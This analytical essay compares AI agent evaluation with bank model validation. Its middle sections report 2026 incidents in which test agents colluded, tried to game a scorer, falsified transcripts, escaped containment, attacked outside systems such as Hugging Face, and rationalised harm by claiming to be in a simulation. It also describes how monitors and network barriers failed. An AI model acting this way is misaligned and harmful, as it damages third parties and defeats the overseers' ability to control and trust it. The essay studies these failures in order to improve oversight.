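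The proposed comparison is between an automated workflow without a language model and the same workflow plus one agent task. The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if the automated workflow missed it. If an ordinary test could catch that fault in future, the bank adds the test to the workflow, which strengthens the baseline for the next round.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tested the scoring on six versions of an invented credit scorecard with five planted faults. The automated workflow reported three of the faults. It missed a group of borrowers with 45 defaults where the model had predicted 20, and a study that lacked the evidence to check for unequal effects on different groups. Ahmadi Achachlouei then used five simple scripts in place of agents. One repeated whatever the workflow had reported, one always asked for more evidence, one reported harmless differences as faults, one accepted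 every claim the developer made, and one gave ideal answers.

A conventional score could not separate the four bad scripts, since each found three of the five faults. Under the new scoring, none of the scripts found either of the two faults that mattered. When the bank's workflow gained a test for the unexpected defaults, the script that only repeated the workflow's reports rose from three to four out of five on the conventional score, although the script itself had not changed.

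Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested a real agent, so it is not known how much of the gain comes from agents. The paper estimates that, with a fixed cost of $100,000, another $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, an agent would have to save 67 staff hours per validation to cover its costs if the bank does ten validations, or 14 hours if it does fifty. The test programs also needed validating. Earlier versions passed all of their own checks, 62 out of 62 in one case, but contained faults that made the results misleading.

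The same reasoning applies to Dixon's portfolio. The version with market signals and no language model had a Sharpe ratio of 1.60, so the language model can account for at most the remaining 0.08.

### Agents without a list of states

Dixon could test the portfolio agent's beliefs because the agent had to report them as probabilities for five states Dixon had listed. A general-purpose agent has no such list, so testers have to infer its beliefs from what it says and does.

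This is possible in simple cases. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked language models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, whether to order a test and whether to accept a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief in each case as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, it explained 60% to 90% of the variation. A tester could ask the refund agent similar questions about pairs of accounts, and check whether it deletes records that it elsewhere says are probably not duplicates.

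Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, and they may change during a task. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs shifted as they reasoned, so a belief measured at the start may not be the one the model acts on. Dixon treats the language model as approximating Bayes' rule, but the evidence for that is mixed. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models working without step-by-step reasoning could not reliably make even simple updates, and chose worse experiments as a result. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models can update roughly as Bayes' rule requires but get worse over long interactions, and agents do much of their work in such interactions.

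Knowing which beliefs to ask about is harder. Smolin and Wilder specified one yes-or-no question for each subject. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes a case for treating agents as Bayesian, but only if they don't rule out anything that can happen. If an agent gives zero probability to two people sharing a name and address, the update formula multiplies every new piece of evidence by zero, so the agent will never discover its mistake. A tester will also miss the mistake if they haven't thought of that possibility.

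Goals are just as hard to specify. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* recommends that firms review an agent's reward function as carefully as any other risk policy. A bank that trains its own trading agent can do that. The retailer can review only its own instruction, "clear the backlog", because the developer trained the underlying model on rewards the retailer has never seen.

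Dixon's equations also leave out the effect of the agent's actions on the next state, which the usual POMDP includes. This is reasonable for a small investor whose trades don't move the economy, but general-purpose agents change their environment all the time. The refund agent changes the database it later reads, and after it deletes a record, the evidence that the record belonged to a real customer may be gone.

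The retailer could still make one risky decision testable in Dixon's way. Before each deletion, software could require the agent to state the probability that the accounts are duplicates, and block the deletion if it is below 99.5%. A clerk could then check 1,000 of the pairs that passed. If 30 pairs turned out to belong to different people, the agent's beliefs would be badly calibrated, and the retailer could withdraw its permission to delete accounts. But the retailer would have to know beforehand that deletion was worth testing.

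## The 2026 security tests in which agents reached real systems

The retailer missed the deletions because nobody had thought to test for them. OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when agents they were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies were measuring how well their agents could hack, and had reduced or removed the usual safeguards so that the tests would show the agents' full ability. Neither had told its agents to attack an outside organisation.

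### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw. To prove it got in, the agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data stored inside the target. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, highly persistent one. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

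About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July an attack began on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and about 700 of these agents joined it.

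Some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw that the agent had to exploit could not be used to get in. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on one of these tasks. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly.

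As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents could have cheated successfully on the first night, but they spent days trying to fool or tamper with a scorer they had misunderstood. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

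Faulty benchmark tasks usually only distort a score, but these gave hundreds of agents a reason to look for a way around the test. The runs also stopped being independent. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 runs that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The rule of three assumes independent runs, so it can't be applied to 1,200 agents that are exchanging ideas.

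JPMorgan's reviewers had to rely on data from the people under review, and the investigators at OpenAI had a similar difficulty. The agents did extensive research on how to alter their own transcripts, and small falsifications by agents appeared in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable, and its data was missing a small part of the activity. Its counts are therefore estimates.

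METR did not investigate the damage to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, milder failure of the same kind. Staff had been using a model for long tasks and told it to post the results of one experiment only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results on the website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the benchmark cited it. The company's tests before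 internal use had not revealed this behaviour.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. All four took place in hacking exercises built by Irregular, Anthropic's outside evaluation partner. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

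| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into third parties' accounts | Concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
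| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the exercises.

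The incidents were rare. The three incidents from July involved six runs, according to the technology news site TechSpot, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic had searched. A validator who read a random 3,000 of those runs would have had about a 12% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's first search missed the set of runs that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

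Anthropic's audits before release had not found misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

### When the test does the damage

A bank's backtest can't harm a customer, because a bad model does damage only when somebody lends or trades on its output. A pilot with real customers is riskier, so a sensible bank keeps it small. But testing an agent requires letting it act, so the safety of the test depends on the barrier between the agent and real systems.

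Tests of hacking ability are especially dangerous because the agent may have fewer safeguards during validation than after release. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three main incidents. Removing safeguards made the test a better measure of the models' abilities, but it also meant that containment relied more on the network barrier, which had a gap.

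The ability to rerun an agent thousands of times is an advantage over testing against markets, but it also multiplies the damage from a faulty setup. Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent over a weekend on a copy of its system that still contains a working key to the real payment service. If the agent pays one $40 refund in each of 3,000 runs, the retailer will lose $120,000.

The retailer could find that key by running an ordinary script that uses the agent's credentials to try to send one cent to a real account. If the payment goes through, the agent shouldn't start. Testers should also check that each task has a permitted solution, or at least that the agent can report that there is none and stop. They should tell the agent which systems it may access. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead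 much less often.

An agent that will work on the internet may behave differently in a test that is entirely sealed off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Testers who want that much realism need to be able to stop the agent at once, because the people it might harm haven't agreed to take part. A list of only the developer's losses would leave out Hugging Face and the owners of the 15 systems.

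### How evaluation awareness affects the results

Testers usually worry that an agent will recognise a test and behave better because of it. Suppose the refund agent recognises the imitation shop in 90% of runs and never deletes a record in those runs. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are informative, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. If the agent recognises every test, the clean runs give no upper bound. Apollo Research ran into this problem with Claude 4.6.

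At Anthropic the models made the opposite mistake, treating real systems as part of a test. This could have been an innocent error, so Anthropic investigated whether the models' stated beliefs explained their actions. It restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the incident with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking at much the same rate and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

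Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the history that led up to it. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. The model therefore seems to have been able to read the evidence correctly, but to have read it in a way that let it continue. When Anthropic asked it afterwards about possible harm, it admitted more if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

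These results are a problem for Dixon's method, which tests an agent's stated beliefs separately from its actions. A tester who asked Mythos 5 how likely it was to be in a simulation would have learned little about what it would do if that probability fell. Anthropic now regrets relying in July on the models' own statements as evidence of their beliefs.

The same uncertainty affects its newer tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Their rate on real systems could be close to zero if they would stop there, or about 30% if the statement is an excuse, as it seems to have been for Mythos 5. Repeating the simulation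 would not show which is true.

OpenAI's agents knew that a scorer would judge them, but this did not make them behave better. Their mistaken idea of how the scorer worked led them to Hugging Face. An agent that knows it is being tested can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use, and a validator who doesn't know which can't correct for the error with a fixed margin.

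One partial remedy is to build tests from real work. After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A replay may be harder for an agent to distinguish from ordinary work than an invented office is. But replays only cover failures that have already happened. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that tests before release have to be combined with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause.

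### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The pause applied to the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

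The company was also cautious because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework. A test of Astra therefore needed a stronger barrier than the one the July agents had got through.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something worrying. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

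The July agents had been communicating for more than two days before they attacked Hugging Face, so an hour's delay would have been short enough to prevent the attack if the new monitoring had recognised the problem early. An hour is still a long time for these agents, which were exchanging more than 500 messages and files an hour on average.

Despite these measures, another escape occurred on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and its shutdown switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month it announced that its most advanced, or frontier, models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier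 model training*.

In November, OpenAI brought the new controls together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires one review before staff use the model and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Before and during use by staff, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

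This moves scrutiny to an earlier stage. The risk assessments in OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, covered released models and, only in some cases, models in internal use. A bank model can do little harm on a developer's computer, so reviewing it before first use is early enough, but OpenAI's agents did damage before anyone had decided to use them.

OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and its systems automatically stop work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The 35 seconds start at the order, so the figure excludes the time it takes to notice a problem. Training models offline also leaves more for the review before internal use to establish, because a model may first access the live internet after that review.

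### A safety case compared with a validation report

Passing each review requires evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives guidelines for assembling it during training. It calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people.

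The retailer might claim that its refund agent will not permanently destroy a customer's record. It could support this claim by showing that the agent can't delete anything without approval, that clerks reject bad requests, and that staff can restore any record deleted by mistake. Each point needs its own evidence, such as a deletion attempt that the software blocked, a trial with planted duplicates, and a practice restoration. The retailer also has to list its assumptions, for example that nobody will give the agent another password.

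| | Bank validation report | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the argument | Reviewers who did not build the model | Normally the developer |
| What they have to establish | Whether the model works as intended and where it fails | That the system is acceptably safe for a stated use |
| Who carries the burden of proof | The model's owner in principle, but reviewers often have to find a fault to stop it | The developer |
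| What counts as evidence | The model's theory and data, test results and comparisons with real outcomes | Test results, design limits, attacks on the barriers, monitoring records and reasons why these are enough |

The difference in the burden of proof is partly a matter of habit. SR 11-7 also told banks to validate models before using them, so an unvalidated model was not presumed safe. But JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model without a proper backtest. In a safety case, the lack of a proper backtest would have been a gap in the Chief Investment Office's argument, and the office would have had to fill it or accept a narrower use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise puts the burden on AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

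A developer making the case for its own system may choose evidence that supports the answer it wants. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI plans to counter this. A team member who did not write the case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, any one of whom can veto the training run.

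This gives the reviewers more standing than JPMorgan's had. Under the guidelines, training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the safety case if a newly found flaw could invalidate it. At JPMorgan, the traders could go on using the model without anyone having to check whether the spreadsheets had been automated.

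Independence is weaker because the dissenting author works for the same company as the people whose argument they criticize, and may be their close colleague. A research leader with a veto also has reasons to want the run to continue. One source says that auditors should have enough access to verify the claims, and that the safety case should be open to internal oversight bodies.

Internal review also depends on reviewers feeling free to dissent. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company had fired them and that this had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. The letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal, but the fear it describes would weaken any internal review, even one with formal vetoes.

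OpenAI acknowledges that its guidelines fall short. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving, thinks the problem is culture rather than a missing rule. He argued in October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

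Combining safeguards may be the hardest part of the argument to make rigorous. Suppose tests show that an agent attempts something harmful in at most one task in 1,000, and that a monitor misses one harmful attempt in 20. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through in at most one task in 20,000. A large part of the appeal of a safety case is that a developer could argue for that rate without running the tens of thousands of failure-free tests needed to show it directly.

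But the failures may not be independent. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. If most of the agent's harmful attempts come with similarly persuasive reasoning, the monitor could miss nearly all of them, and the rate of harm would again be close to one in 1,000. The developer would have to measure the monitor's miss rate on the runs it has fewest of, those in which the agent had reasoned its way into doing harm.

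## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

An outsider may find it easier than a colleague to challenge a developer's safety case. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems. These assessors can see far more than earlier outside testers could, but the company decides how much they see, and the terms published so far give them no power to stop a release.

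### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Evaluation awareness can also distort the results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in development, so no test of a finished model could have prevented the attack.

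METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little an outside tester may be able to establish. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time. OpenAI supplied the model, a version without some safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

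METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

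METR did find it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that OpenAI had told METR about it, which suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. If later models misbehave less, however, METR may become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A tester needs access to the company's monitoring and training records, not just the model, to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour well.

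### What OpenAI promised and what it announced

In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

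On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models, including versions saved during training; training data; test results; monitoring records; some contact with researchers |
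| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings show about its training and alignment | Models for Goodfire's researchers to analyse on site |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents |

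METR has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. In an earlier three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

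Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its work most resembles a bank validation, because it starts from specific claims and checks whether they are true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims: training did not reward subversion, demanding tests do not produce it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

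The claim about internal use is a form of outcomes analysis, because it concerns what models did in real work. It depends on the claim about detection, because if OpenAI's monitors cannot recognise the reasoning behind subversion, a record with no attempts is weak evidence that none occurred. Apollo Research would do well to settle the detection claim first.

METR can set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run, although it agrees with OpenAI in advance on what it can see. Goodfire, by contrast, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it helps the developer more than it checks the developer's work. US law bars accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, because a firm that helps design a system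 is badly placed to criticise it afterwards.

### Access, conversations and publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff spend six weeks on site, starting in early December. They can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers of its report should therefore at least learn which tests it could not do, whereas JPMorgan's reviewers accepted a short backtest in private.

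OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it also gives OpenAI some control over who reviews its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, which generally restrict moves between a reviewer and the company under review.

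If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the usual route fails. Without these options, the people whose work is under review could settle the dispute themselves.

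The rules on conversations are tighter. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

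Limiting interviews to a list of approved employees can keep an assessor from learning about a serious problem. Suppose 5% of the relevant staff know about a serious gap in the monitoring and would mention it if asked. An assessor who interviews 15 of the relevant staff at random has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95^15) of speaking to at least one person who knows. If the approved list leaves those people out, the chance is zero, even if nobody meant to hide anything. An employee who fears for their job is also unlikely to approach an assessor who must then tell OpenAI.

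The publication rules improve on earlier ones. In November 2025 OpenAI said it reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its standard contract treated results from unreleased models as confidential. In June, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

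Under the new terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to discuss the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

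Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will cover only released ones. This restriction seems hard to justify on safety grounds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. If Transluce found something similar, the Safety and Security Committee would receive the full report, but Transluce would not tell Hugging Face.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

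The programme disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx wanted interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots."

Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

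OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has fallen short, but points out that it let these groups in voluntarily and that they are credible. OpenAI has presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

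Narrow access weakens a reassuring finding more than an alarming one. One clear case of a model sabotaging its monitor would be important evidence even if the assessor had seen only a tenth of the records. Finding no sabotage in that tenth would be weak evidence about the rest, especially if OpenAI had chosen which tenth to show. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo Research unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo Research could still find something alarming in the records it was allowed to see.

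### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic had assessors inside the company before OpenAI announced its programme. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, staffing, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

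Developers who improve their models faster have less time to test what each version does. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured improvement using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's older models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress has doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2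 times the old rate without AI's help.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have shown outsiders whether Anthropic's use of computing power matched its statements about safety, and METR's disclosure that Anthropic dropped it also helps them judge those statements.

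Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing but cannot check METR's reasoning without the evidence itself.

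METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. In a field with so few experts, such offers will be common, and excluding everyone who receives one might leave nobody to do the work. Disclosure and a second reviewer seem a fair compromise, although a longer assessment would need a firmer rule.

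METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. A section of Anthropic's February risk report argued that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion.

In November METR reviewed the same section of the August report. This time it agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In expertise and independence, the review is close to what bankers call effective challenge. Under SR 11-7, it would also matter whether Anthropic changed anything because of the review.

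### Bank validators and resident examiners

A large US bank has two kinds of reviewers in its offices. Its own validators check the models, and government examiners check the bank, including its validators. Embedded assessors have some features of both.

| | Embedded assessors | Bank validators | Government examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI took no fee; the companies supplied computing | The bank | An agency, often funded by compulsory fees on banks |
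| Who appoints them | The company picks the organisation and may vet its staff | The bank | The agency |
| What they may see | What the company agrees to show | The model, its data and its documentation | The bank's records, by law |
| Who reads the findings | The public, after redactions | Managers, auditors and examiners | The bank and its supervisors |
| Power to stop a launch | None in the published terms | They can restrict a model if management backs them | The agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice |

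An outside assessor is more independent than a bank's validator, because an AI company cannot demote METR's staff or cut their bonuses. But a validator works at the bank all year, knows its systems, can talk to colleagues informally and usually has some formal role in approving a model. An assessor's only sanction is to publish its findings, and a company that dislikes them can decline to invite the assessor back. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

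Bank examiners, unlike OpenAI's outside assessors, don't need an invitation. US law lets them inspect a national bank thoroughly and question its officers under oath. A bank that asked examiners to consult it before each conversation with an unapproved employee would probably be refused. This legal right of access is the largest difference between the two arrangements, and OpenAI's goodwill can't substitute for it, because OpenAI could change its mind.

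Examiners with legal powers can still miss problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, but they did not grasp the danger of the London portfolio before newspapers reported on it. Senate investigators blamed the bank for withholding information and the OCC for failing to follow up on the reports it received of breached risk limits.

### Who can delay a release

The Safety and Security Committee is the most powerful outside body at OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed that the committee can halt the release of a model. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice.

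Kolter's testimony partly meets SR 11-7's test of whether reviewers get anything changed. But a request is weaker than an order, and two requests show only that the committee was willing to object. To judge its standing, an outsider would also need to know how long a delay it requested, what OpenAI did in response, and how many releases the committee let through.

The committee is also not fully independent. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page critical of OpenAI's governance, nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Directors on both boards have a duty to the non-profit's mission while overseeing a business that needs to release products, a conflict that Kolter, at least, does not have.

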